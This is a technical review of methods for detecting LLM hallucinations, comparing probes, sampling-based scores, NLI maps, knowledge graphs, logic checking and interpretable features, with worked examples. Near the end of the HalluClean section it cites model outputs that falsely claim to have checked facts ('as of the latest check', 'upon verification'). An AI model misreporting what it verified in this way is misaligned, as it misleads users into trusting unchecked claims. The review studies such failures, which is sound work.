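Reasoning clearly doesn't erase the internal signal, since the best results came from the model trained to reason at length. Cheng and colleagues, however, had found that perplexity and several other untrained scores were close to guessing on a number of that model's tasks. The two studies used different questions and labels, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests detectors may need labelled examples to find the signal in reasoned answers. The probe's elaborate design helped a good deal with Llama but very little with DeepSeek.

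The paper also reports accuracy, which makes its method look better than it is. The method judged 78 percent of the Llama chains correctly at the final step, but about 73 percent of that model's answers were hallucinations, so a detector that flagged every answer as a hallucination would have been right nearly as often.

The main advantage of a running score would be to stop a model early, but the step probes caught only about a third of the errors in the first third of Llama's chains, compared with over 80 percent in the last third. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller number of errors early on and partly to weaker evidence. A different threshold would catch more early errors but raise more false alarms. The probes nonetheless ranked steps slightly better early in the chain, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.82 at the end.

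In the example chains, the overall score tended to rise quickly after an error and fall only after several sound steps. Because the score falls slowly, a single "but wait" does not count as a full recovery, but a user may also see a warning for some time after the model has corrected itself.

Lu and colleagues call the running scores interpretable evidence. The scores do locate the problem, because a user can find and read the step where the score jumped, which in the canal example would be the sentence with the date 1896. But the probe doesn't show why the score jumped, and that step did not necessarily produce the final answer. The labels may overstate the connection between the steps and the answer. Claude considered whether the final answer was correct when annotating the chains, and the researchers then removed chains that broke their rules of logical consistency, such as those that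 went from wrong reasoning to a right answer. The written steps are least likely to explain the answer in those chains, so the test leaves out the cases where a step-by-step warning could mislead a user most.

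## Alternatives that check samples, claims and logical steps

A detector can compare texts instead of relying on one piece of free reasoning or on hidden states. Some methods compare an answer with other answers from the same model. Others split the answer or its reasoning into parts and check each part against a source, a database of facts or the rules of logic. Users can inspect what these methods compare, so the verdicts should be easier to interpret, but most of the methods still use a language model for some steps.

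### Counting meanings

SelfCheckGPT-Prompt asks a language model whether each sample supports a sentence. A cheaper variant, SelfCheckGPT-NLI, gives this job to a natural language inference (NLI) model, a fairly small model trained to estimate whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The score of sentence $r_i$ is the average probability that it contradicts a sample:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradiction} \mid r_i, \text{sample}_n).$$

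In the earlier example with the Suez Canal, the false date would again score 0.85 if the NLI model assigned probabilities of 0 or 1 in every comparison. The comparison uses no prompt whose wording could change the verdict. The same texts always get the same score, though a new set of samples can change the score.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares whole answers. It groups two answers together if an NLI model finds that each entails the other. "It opened in 1869" and "The opening was in 1869" pass this test. "It opened in November 1869" entails "It opened in 1869" but not the reverse, so a strict test would separate them although both are true.

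Suppose ten samples fall into three meanings: six give 1869, three give 1896 and one gives 1859. With $p_k$ as the share of samples in group $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats. A user who sees the three groups learns which dates compete and how often each occurs, and since the score depends only on the groups, they are a faithful account of it. Like EigenScore, though, the score is the same whether the user received 1869 or 1896.

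*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes, in common terms, several other ways researchers have proposed to turn such comparisons into a score. Let $P$ be a matrix that records how strongly each sample entails each other sample. One simple score is the mean pairwise distance, $1 - \text{mean}(P)$. In the example, 46 of the 100 pairs agree (36 + 9 + 1, counting each sample's comparison with itself), so the distance is 0.54.

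To estimate how good any such score could be, the researchers trained a neural network to predict hallucinations from the whole matrix. With three models on two question-answering datasets, the best existing score always came close to the network's result. The network only estimates the limit, but the result suggests that a cleverer formula would gain little, because the samples contain little further information.

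### Errors that every sample repeats

If all ten samples give 1896, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible score. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer repeated this way a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They compared a model's most likely answer with 15 random samples and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent only if all 16 had the same meaning.

They counted these errors in nine models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 series, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

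The researchers then tested detectors on four models and two datasets. In each test, all the wrong answers were of one kind. The table shows the published AUROCs averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
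| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The failure of semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. If every self-consistent error scores 0, it can never score above a correct answer, and at best it ties with correct answers that also score 0. The AUROC is then half the share of correct answers with zero entropy, so it can't exceed 0.5. (Two of the eight published values are slightly higher, presumably because the detector drew its own ten samples and a few of those varied.)

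The results for the probes are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't prevent a probe from detecting one. The probes lost accuracy, especially on a new dataset, but still did much better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues found a similar weakness when a model had learned a connection between the subject and the wrong answer. The two kinds of error may overlap, but Tan and colleagues didn't test for this or determine what causes self-consistent errors.

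The overall accuracy of a sampling method depends on the share of errors that are self-consistent. With the averages in the table, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of 0.74 if a third of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. Sampling could therefore be less reliable for a larger model, even if it made fewer mistakes, if a larger share of them were self-consistent.

### Asking a second model

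A second model may not share the first model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The larger model's greater knowledge probably explains part of this difference.

Tan and colleagues used a second model as an observer and trained a probe on its hidden states. They combined this probe's score $s_V$ with the score $s_M$ of a probe on the model that wrote the answer:

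$$s = (1 - \lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V.$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ on separate data. On self-consistent errors, the combination raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same dataset and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other dataset.

A closer test with answers from Qwen2.5-7B shows where the gain came from. The probe on that model's own hidden states scored 0.825.

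| Second model | Best $\lambda$ | Second model's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave the original model's probe zero weight. Adding a large second model therefore works mostly by replacing the first model's signal with a better one. This fits the earlier finding that an observer can detect errors about as well as the model that made them. The second model improves accuracy, but the user still gets a number from a probe rather than a readable reason.

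Xue and colleagues instead compare the two models' answers, which a user can read. They sample answers from both models and compute the mean pairwise distance between the two sets. If the second model always gave the correct answer, the average agreement between the sets would estimate the probability that the first model is right. Real second models are less reliable, but adding one raised the estimated limit on accuracy, even when it was weaker than the first. A weighted average of the two distances came close to the new limit.

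Suppose the first model always answers 1896, while the second answers 1869 nine times out of ten and 1896 the other time. The distance within the first model's answers is 0 and the distance between the models is 0.9, so with equal weights the combined score is 0.45. If the first model had always answered 1869, the score would have been 0.05.

To save computation, Xue and colleagues also propose a two-stage version that consults the second model only when the first model's answers disagree moderately. If the distance between those answers is below a lower threshold, the procedure accepts the answer without consulting the second model. It would therefore miss errors that sampling alone can't catch, such as the ten identical wrong dates.

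Agreement among samples is also a poor test of whether an answer fits a supplied text. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) reports that semantic entropy and similar methods detect extrinsic hallucinations but generally fail on intrinsic ones. A model that misreads a passage may misread it the same way every time. When a source is available, a detector can instead compare the answer with it directly.

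### Mapping an answer against its source

*Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents HaluMap, a method that divides the source and the answer into segments, usually sentences. A natural language inference (NLI) model compares every source segment with every answer segment and gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither. The user can view the results as a heat map with a column for each answer segment.

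NLI models sometimes report contradictions where none exist. In one news article, the model found that a sentence about psychology and inward rage contradicted many other sentences of the same article. HaluMap corrects for this by comparing the source with itself, on the assumption that a document rarely contradicts itself. It then subtracts each source sentence's average score within its own document:

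$$\tilde{c}_{m,n} = c_{m,n} - \bar{c}_m.$$

Suppose a source sentence has a contradiction score of 0.7 with a summary sentence. If the source sentence averages 0.6 within its own article, the corrected score is 0.1. If it averages 0.05, the corrected score is 0.65 and the warning remains. HaluMap corrects the entailment scores $e_{m,n}$ in the same way.

For an overall verdict, HaluMap finds the best support for each answer segment and takes the average:

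$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_m \tilde{e}_{m,n}.$$

A low value suggests hallucination. HaluMap achieved a balanced accuracy of 75.8 percent on a collection of five summary datasets, compared with 70.7 for SummaC, an earlier NLI method, and 74.0 for ChatGPT with written reasoning. On a second collection, HaluMap scored 69.6 percent and SummaC 67.9, while MiniCheck, which is trained for the task, reached 74.7. The correction added 1.4 points on the first collection and 1.8 on the second.

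HaluMap mainly addresses the lack of a readable reason for a verdict, because its map shows which sentence lacks support. The map can be more useful than the overall score. Suppose nine sentences of a summary have support of 0.9 and the tenth, which is false, has 0.05. The average is 0.815, higher than that of a sound summary whose ten sentences all have 0.8. The overall score would wrongly rank the first summary above the second, but the map would still show the weak sentence.

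The map is faithful to the reported verdicts if it shows the user entailment scores, because those scores produced the verdicts. Chen and colleagues explain the correction with an example that shows contradiction scores, which the reported verdicts do not use. A map of contradiction scores can point to different sentences, because a sentence can lack support without contradicting anything. Neither map explains why the NLI model gave a particular score.

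The method also looks for support in one source segment at a time, so a summary sentence that combines facts from two source sentences may not get full support from either.

### Comparing graphs of facts

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *KEA Explain*, turn texts into knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Their method can compare an answer with a supplied document or with Wikidata, a public database of facts. The answer about the Suez Canal would go through five steps:

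1. A language model extracts the triples (Suez Canal, connects, Mediterranean Sea), (Suez Canal, connects, Red Sea) and (Suez Canal, opened in, 1896).
2. A program looks up the names in Wikidata and retrieves related facts. The language model extracts more triples from descriptions in Wikidata and Wikipedia. For each triple in the answer, the program keeps the most similar reference triple, such as (Suez Canal, opened in, 1869).
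3. The program gives the same label to names and relations with similar meanings, so that a difference in wording doesn't count as a difference in fact.
4. A formula called the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel scores how similar the two graphs are, from 0 to 1. The program flags the answer if the score is below a threshold.
5. For a flagged answer, the program looks for pairs of triples that agree in two parts and differ in the third. It works out the change that would make them match, here replacing 1896 with 1869, and a language model puts this into words.

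The kernel first counts the labels that the two graphs share. It then gives each node a new label that combines its old one with those of its neighbours, counts again, and repeats this for five rounds. In a simplified calculation that ignores the names of the relations and treats each link as running both ways, the canal graphs compare as follows:

| Round | Nodes with matching labels | Matches out of 4 |
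|---|---|---|
| Start | Suez Canal, Mediterranean Sea, Red Sea | 3 |
| 1 | Mediterranean Sea, Red Sea | 2 |
| 2 to 5 | none | 0 in each round |

After the first round, the label of the canal includes the date, so it no longer matches. After the second, the labels of the two seas no longer match either. The kernel counts 5 matches out of a possible 24, a score of 0.21. If the answer had contained only the false date, the score would have been 1 out of 12, or 0.08. The score for the same error therefore depends on how many other facts appear with it. Haskins and Adams suspect that short texts make their method too sensitive to small differences.

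They chose the threshold that gave the best result on each dataset: 0.15 and 0.5 for two sets of summaries, and 0.3 for GPT-3's biographies. A score of 0.21 would pass at 0.15 but fail at 0.3 and 0.5. The method needs no labelled examples to train a classifier, but a user with a new kind of text still wouldn't know which threshold to use.

On the two sets of summaries, KEA Explain reached balanced accuracies of 76.1 and 71.1 percent. On the biographies, it had an F1 score of 0.841, close to the 0.879 reported for SelfCheckGPT. Its score is misleading because 73 percent of the sentences contained errors, so flagging every sentence would give an F1 of about 0.84. The balanced accuracy was only 52.3 percent, which means it flagged about 94 percent of the accurate sentences. Haskins and Adams attribute the false alarms to specialised facts that their program could not retrieve from Wikidata.

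The method's main advantage is its explanations, which state what would have to change for the claim to be true. For example, one summary stated that the cricketer Ben Stokes broke his neck, and the explanation was that he had broken his wrist by punching a locker. The researchers rated 20 explanations for detail, completeness, accuracy and trustworthiness. The average rating was 4.85 out of 5 for the most inconsistent summaries, but 3.15 for the least inconsistent ones, where a user probably needs the most help.

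These explanations do not always reflect how the program reached its verdict. The kernel produces the verdict by comparing the answer with the selected reference triples, while a separate search through the full graphs finds conflicting pairs for the explanation. In the canal example, both depend on the date. But if Wikidata had no opening date, the most similar triple might concern something else. The score would still be low, so the program would flag the answer without a conflicting pair to explain why.

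A language model also influences the comparison before the kernel runs. The extraction prompt gives it both texts and asks it to represent similar triples in the same way. This prevents false alarms over wording, but the model could remove a real difference too. The third step could also hide an error, because the graphs would become identical if the program considered 1869 and 1896 similar enough to share a label. A user who sees only the final explanation would not know that either had happened.

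### When a more elaborate graph check does worse

GraphEval, which Sansford and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses graphs more simply. A language model extracts triples from the answer only, and an NLI model checks each triple against the source text. On SummEval, the first of the two sets of summaries above, this method raised the balanced accuracy of three NLI models by 4 to 11 percentage points. HHEM's rose from 66.0 to 71.5 percent. GraphEval also shows the user which triple failed.

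*Graphing the Truth* (Agrawal, 2025) tried to improve on this with GraphEval+, which also extracts triples from the source, finds those most similar to each claim and gives only those to the NLI model. This was meant to avoid giving the NLI model long source texts and to let users trace each claim to its evidence. But balanced accuracy fell to 53.0 percent, barely better than guessing.

Agrawal names failed triple extraction as a likely contributing factor. When the language model produced no usable triples, GraphEval+ counted the summary as a hallucination, so a user would see a warning about the summary when the fault lay in the checking program.

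Some arithmetic suggests that this was not the only cause. If a detector flags every summary whose extraction fails, it catches all the hallucinations in that group but passes none of the sound summaries, so its balanced accuracy there is 50 percent. Let $f$ be the share of summaries with failed extraction, and suppose the method otherwise worked as well as GraphEval and failures were equally common among sound and hallucinated summaries. To get the observed result, we would need

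$$0.5f + 0.715(1 - f) = 0.53,$$

which gives $f = 0.86$. Unless extraction failed for most summaries, something else must have gone wrong too. One possibility is that the selected triples left out context that the NLI model needed.

A simpler method in the same study supports this explanation. It leaves sentences whole, replaces pronouns with the names they refer to and gives the sentences to HHEM. The method scored 67 percent, or 70 percent when HHEM also received the sentences immediately before and after. It took about half an hour, compared with about eight hours for GraphEval+.

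Agrawal also built a display that plots each claim by its NLI score and its similarity to the source, and links it to the most similar source statements. In one example, the claim that a character symbolises the preservation of traditional practices got an NLI score of only 0.24. The display linked it to a source statement in which the character argues that the practices are intrinsic to the town's identity. A user who reads both can decide that the low score is too strong a warning, so showing the evidence can help even when the automatic verdict is poor.

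### Translating reasoning into logic

Graphs work well for simple facts but not for arguments in which one step follows from another. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, check a chain of thought by translating it into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and general rules. A language model translates each step into a formula $F_i$. A solver, which is a conventional program that tests logical relationships, then compares the formula with the set $K$ of statements accepted so far:

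1. If $F_i$ follows from $K$ ($K \models F_i$), the step is valid.
2. If $K$ implies that $F_i$ is false ($K \models \neg F_i$), the step is a contradiction.
3. If neither is true, the language model proposes premises $P_i$ from the source or from common sense. The program discards any that conflict with $K$. If $F_i$ follows from $K$ and the remaining premises, the step is valid. Otherwise it is ungrounded.
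4. If the language model can't express the step as a formula after several attempts, the step is untranslatable.

Suppose the source gives 1869 as the opening date of the Suez Canal, and the question is how long the canal had been open in 1910. The table shows how the method should label some possible steps:

| Step | Formula or obstacle | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The canal opened in 1869. | opened = 1869, with a premise from the source | valid |
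| In 1910 it had been open for 41 years. | open(1910) = 41, with the common-sense premise open($y$) = $y$ − opened | valid |
| In 1910 it had been open for 14 years. | open(1910) = 14, but the accepted statements imply 41 | contradiction |
| Most of the ships were British. | no premise in the source supports it | ungrounded |
| It probably disappointed some investors. | "probably" has no direct equivalent in this logic | untranslatable |

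Users can learn from these labels what kind of fault to look for, but the labels depend on the exact formulas. In an example from the paper, Charlie was born in 2005, so he is at most 18 in 2023. The paper states that the solver would report a contradiction if the step had said "at most 15" instead. But the premise sets only an upper limit of 18, and someone aged 14 would satisfy both statements, so the solver would find no contradiction. The step should count as ungrounded unless the language model supplied another premise.

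Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also did the translation. They report how many chains passed and how many of those ended in a correct answer. The last column follows from these figures and the overall accuracy.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers among chains that passed | Correct answers among chains that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial logic problems) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
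| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

Passing VeriCoT's check was a much better sign of a correct answer on artificial logic problems than on the other two datasets. On biomedical questions, a chain that failed was almost as likely to have a correct answer as one that passed. Used to detect false answers, VeriCoT would have flagged about three quarters of the biomedical chains, and four in five of those had correct answers. A chain with a correct answer can still contain a bad step, so VeriCoT may be better at checking reasoning than these figures suggest, but they don't measure that directly.

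The logical check also depends on premises that a language model writes. When the researchers switched off the premise-writing step, between 0.6 and 3.3 percent of the chains passed. These premises can be false. If there were no source and the model wrongly offered "the canal opened in 1896" as common knowledge, the conclusion that the canal had been open for 14 years in 1910 would still follow through valid steps. As a safeguard, the researchers use a separate prompt to have a language model judge the premises. It accepted between 84 and 93 percent of the common-sense premises, but a model that has learned the same false date will accept it too.

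VeriCoT lists the premises, so a user can read them and reject a false one. The translation into formulas is harder to inspect because most users can't read formulas. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the solver proves only that the formulas follow from one another, and that the translation or the premises may be wrong. Given the formulas, the solver's result faithfully explains the label and will be the same on every run, but a new translation could produce a different label.

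None of this shows that the written reasoning produced the model's answer. VeriCoT tests whether the steps in a chain are sound, which is Barez and colleagues' first condition for a faithful chain, but not whether the answer depends on those steps.

When the researchers showed the model the errors and had it rewrite its reasoning, the share of chains that passed rose by 8 to 15 percentage points. The accuracy of the final answers changed much less, falling from 75.8 to 74.1 percent on ProofWriter and rising from 80.0 to 81.4 percent on tax law and from 81.4 to 82.0 percent on biomedical questions. The rewriting mostly put the model's reasoning into a form that passes the check.

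### Giving written reasoning a set order

*HalluClean* keeps the reasoning in ordinary language but fixes the order of the steps. It uses separate prompts to have the model plan from a description of the task, carry out the plan, give a yes-or-no verdict based on the analysis and, if the verdict is yes, correct the answer. The model writes a new plan for each input, so the content of the check can vary.

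The table compares the accuracy of this procedure with that of directly asking the same model for a verdict. Hallucinations made up half of each test set.

| Task | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, HalluClean | DeepSeek-V3, direct | DeepSeek-V3, HalluClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 59.3% | 66.5% | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| Dialogue | 66.0% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 72.5% |
| Summaries | 55.8% | 69.2% | 66.5% | 67.5% |
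| Unanswerable mathematics problems | 59.5% | 81.5% | 68.0% | 89.5% |
| Contradictions between two texts | 64.0% | 87.0% | 67.3% | 80.3% |

With DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model, the procedure helped a great deal on the last two tasks and hardly at all on the first three. The last two need no outside knowledge, because the model can find the fault by comparing parts of the text. A plan can prompt the model to make those comparisons but can't supply facts the model lacks.

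As in the experiments on prompt wording, some of the gain comes from telling the model what to count as a hallucination rather than from the reasoning. A short task description alone raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.0 to 83.3 percent on contradictions and from 55.8 to 65.3 percent on summaries.

On question answering, the procedure also made GPT-3.5 much more likely to flag answers. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the share of hallucinations it caught rose from about 20 to 70 percent, while the share of correct answers it flagged rose from about 2 to 37 percent. Adding background knowledge to the procedure raised accuracy from 66.5 to 82.3 percent. With the same knowledge but without the procedure, GPT-3.5 reached only 65.3 percent, so the procedure seems to help most when the model has background knowledge to check answers against.

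The reasoning is easy to read, but two of the paper's failure cases cast doubt on its faithfulness. In one, a user asked which song's video got 1.3 million views after one day. The model rejected the answer because, "as of the latest check", that video had over 280 million views. In the other, it rejected the name of an actor's stage role because "upon verification" he had never been in the show. The model had not looked up either fact, since the procedure has no access to outside sources in these tests. A reader can spot the first mistake, since total views are not views after one day. The second explanation contains no such clue, and its claim of verification would make most readers more likely to trust it.

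## Alternatives that make internal signals readable or combine them with written reasoning

A probe's score can be interpreted only in terms of the examples the probe learned from. Some researchers have therefore built detectors from quantities that already have names, or looked for parts of the model whose role they can describe. Others have combined hidden states with the model's written reasoning. A named quantity helps a reader only if it measures what its name suggests and the verdict depends on it.

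### A decision tree over named quantities

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HADEMIF*, feed eight measurements into a decision tree, a classifier that sorts cases by whether each measurement lies above or below certain cut points. All eight come from the scores the model gives to possible next tokens:

- the highest, lowest and average probability
- the entropy
- the margin between the most likely token and the runner-up, and the average margin between pairs of the ten most likely tokens
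- consistency, which is how similar the token scores are across three answers to the same question
- the overall size of the token scores before the model converts them into probabilities

(The average probability can't help, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so have the same average every time.)

Most of these readings have a plain meaning. In one example, the small model GPT-2 XL was asked to name the joint between the hip bone and the sacrum. It seemed confident in its wrong answer, "Intertrochanteric", with a top probability of 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the lowest value in the data and 1 is the highest. But the consistency was only 0.29, compared with 0.69 for the correct answer, "sacroiliac joint". A user who saw these readings could tell that the warning sign was disagreement between the model's answers rather than low confidence in a token.

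The tree itself is harder to read. To train it like a neural network, the researchers made the cut points gradual. If a measurement $x$ has cut points $\beta_1 < \beta_2 < \dots$, the weight of its $k$-th interval is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{kx - \beta_1 - \dots - \beta_{k-1}}{0.1}\right).$$

With cut points at 0.31 and 0.85, a margin of 0.54 counts 87 percent toward the middle interval. A margin of 0.33 counts 55 percent toward the middle interval and 45 percent toward the bottom one, although a printed rule would put it entirely in the middle.

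Each combination of intervals has its own rule, which gives a verdict. Four cut points would divide each of the eight measurements into five intervals, so there could be $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations. A user would need to read only the rule that applied to their answer, and many rules make sense. For example, one flags answers with middling consistency, fairly high entropy and small margins. But another passes answers whose entropy and top probability are both near the top of their ranges, which rarely happens, so probably few training cases supported that rule.

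The verdicts also don't come from labelled hallucinations. HADEMIF has a second part, an ordinary neural network that reads hidden states and is as opaque as any other probe. The two parts together adjust the model's token probabilities. If $u_v$ is the model's score for token $v$, the adjusted probability is

$$\hat{p}(v) \propto \exp\left(u_v - H^{\text{tree}} \log H^{\text{net}}_v\right).$$

In the earlier example, the model gives 1869, 1896 and a third year probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the tree outputs 0.8 and the network gives 0.2 to 1869 and 0.7 to the other years, the probabilities become about 0.73, 0.21 and 0.05. If the tree outputs 0, the probabilities don't change. The readable tree therefore sets the strength of the correction, and the opaque network determines which tokens gain probability.

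Zhou and colleagues trained both parts only to make the correct training answers more probable. A hallucination verdict from the tree therefore means that a strong correction tended to help in similar cases. Those cases probably overlap with hallucinations, but the two aren't the same.

The tree detected hallucinations with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.78 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and 0.84 on TriviaQA. It beat the best of three simple scores (perplexity, entropy and word overlap between answers) by 0.2 to 3.2 points, depending on the dataset and the labelling rule. The tree gives users several readings instead of one, with little gain in accuracy, and they have to generate three answers to get the consistency score.

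### Directions that barely affect the next token

*HARP* looks for a meaningful part of the hidden state itself. A model's final step multiplies the last hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every possible next token. Singular value decomposition splits this step into separate directions:

$$Wh = \sum_i \sigma_i \,(v_i^\top h)\, u_i.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the hidden state, $v_i^\top h$ is how far the state extends along it, and $\sigma_i$ is how strongly that direction affects the token scores. Suppose there are only two directions, with strengths of 3 and 0.1, and the hidden state extends 2 along the first and 5 along the second. They contribute 6 and 0.5 to the token scores, so the larger component has much less effect on the next token.

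The method labels roughly the weakest 5 percent of directions as the reasoning subspace and the rest as the semantic subspace. It is based on the idea that the model keeps intermediate reasoning in directions that the final step does not use. A small neural network scores each token from its component in the reasoning subspace, and the highest token score is the answer's score.

The choice of directions matters. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, HARP had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the same number of randomly chosen directions. The result with Llama-3.1-8B was similar. These high scores call for caution because of how the test questions were selected. The researchers counted a question as known if at least one of ten answers came close to the reference, and they tested on a quarter of the known questions plus all the unknown ones. Nearly every answer to an unknown question is wrong,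 so a detector could score well by recognising subjects the model has learned little about. Cheang and colleagues found errors of that kind much easier to detect.

The comparison with random directions shows that the weakest directions carry a useful signal, but it does not show that the signal is reasoning. These directions are defined only by their small effect on the next token, so they could also hold a measure of confidence or familiarity, or information the model needs later in the sentence.

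An intervention in the paper's appendix doesn't settle this. The researchers asked for the capital of Epsilon, an invented place, and the model answered "Kaiyuan". When they removed the reasoning component at a late layer, the model replied that it lacked the information. But they reported only one prompt, with no control that removed other directions, and some early-layer changes also led the model to decline. It's also unclear why removing a reasoning component should make a model more honest.

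For a user, HARP works much like the token-level probes described earlier. In one example, it gave "Shanghai" a score of 0.73 when an answer named it as the capital of the United States, and it scored every token of the correct answer below 0.01. The user can see from the score which word is doubtful, but can't learn from the term "reasoning subspace" what is wrong with it.

### Attention and alignment when the facts are supplied

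In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) study models that answer from a graph or table of facts written out as text. They propose two signals with more specific meanings than HARP's.

Structural shortcut reliance (SSR) measures how much attention the answer pays to the shortest chain of facts between the question and the correct answer. If $A$ is the share of attention on that chain, averaged over layers, heads and answer tokens, then

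$$\text{SSR} = A - (1 - A) = 2A - 1.$$

A model that puts 86 percent of its attention there has an SSR of 0.72. The researchers expected high SSR values to accompany hallucination, because a model that concentrates on a shortcut may neglect the surrounding facts.

The semantic alignment score (SAS) measures whether the answer's hidden states resemble the supplied facts. For each answer token $t$, it takes the highest cosine similarity between the token's hidden state $h_t$ and the model's representation $g_i$ of any supporting fact, then averages over the $T$ tokens:

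$$\text{SAS} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \cos(h_t, g_i).$$

A low value is meant to show that the model has drifted from the supplied facts toward what it learned in training.

The table divides Llama-2-7B-chat's answers into four groups, by whether each signal was high or low, and shows how often the answers in each group were hallucinated. The one-hop and two-hop questions are about films and require one fact or two connected facts, respectively.

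| Group | One-hop questions | Two-hop questions | Questions about tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| High SSR, high SAS | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low SSR, high SAS | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Low SSR, low SAS | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High SSR, low SAS | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

Answers with low alignment were hallucinated more often in every comparison, so users can interpret this signal roughly as its name suggests. Shortcut reliance is harder to interpret. Among one-hop answers with low alignment, those that relied less on the shortcut were hallucinated twice as often, but on two-hop questions the pattern reversed. On tables, the model was usually wrong whatever the signal values.

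A detector trained on both signals had an AUROC of 0.83 for one-hop questions with Llama 2, compared with 0.55 and 0.63 for the signals alone. If the four groups were about equal in size, ranking answers by their group would give an AUROC of about 0.66, so the trained detector must use finer combinations of the two values, which are harder to put into words.

A more basic problem is that computing either signal requires the correct answer. The program finds the shortest chain by searching from the question to the known answer, then builds the set of supporting facts around that chain. A deployed assistant doesn't have the correct answer, and anyone who does could compare it with the model's directly. Using the correct answer may also inflate the results, because a model's answer that repeats the right name will tend to resemble a fact containing that name. The paper claims to rule out simple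 word overlap, but its reported checks change the order of the facts or the size of the supporting set, and both test SSR rather than SAS.

The researchers describe their analysis as observational. They measured the signals without changing them, so the results don't show that poor alignment causes the errors.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did intervene, using sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to rebuild a hidden state by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many respond to something a person can recognise.

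They looked for features that distinguish names a model knows from names it doesn't:

1. Ask Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. Count a name as known if the model gets at least two facts right, and unknown if it gets them all wrong.
2. Record which features are active at the last token of each name.
3. Subtract the share of unknown names that activate a feature from the share of known names that do. Reverse the subtraction to find features for unknown names.
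4. Choose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name is highest, so that it works for all of them.

One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". A system could use either feature to show users a message they understand, for example that the model doesn't recognise the person in the question.

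So far this is a correlation. The feature might respond to rare spellings without affecting what the model does. To test this, the researchers added the feature's direction $d$ to the hidden state,

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha d,$$

and left the question unchanged. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. The model also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist.

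The added vector was about twice the size of the hidden state. A vector that large might disrupt a model whatever its direction, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested ten random features, at the same strength, as controls. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They also found that the unknown-name feature reduced the attention that normally carries facts from a name to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues describe this transfer as the second stage of recall. The finding partly explains how the feature works and gives it a role in the computation that a probe's direction usually lacks.

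Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines unfamiliar questions by default, but features for known entities override the refusal, sometimes wrongly. Lindsey and colleagues call these errors "misfires" and report that they can cause hallucinations. For example, a model might recognise the name of Ferdinand de Lesseps, who developed the Suez Canal, and so answer a question about his first school without having learned which one it was.

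The reading notes *Seven Mental · 心智七篇* report that the researchers checked their findings by suppressing or injecting features, but the tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. That coverage can help researchers understand a type of error, but a detector needs to cover every answer.

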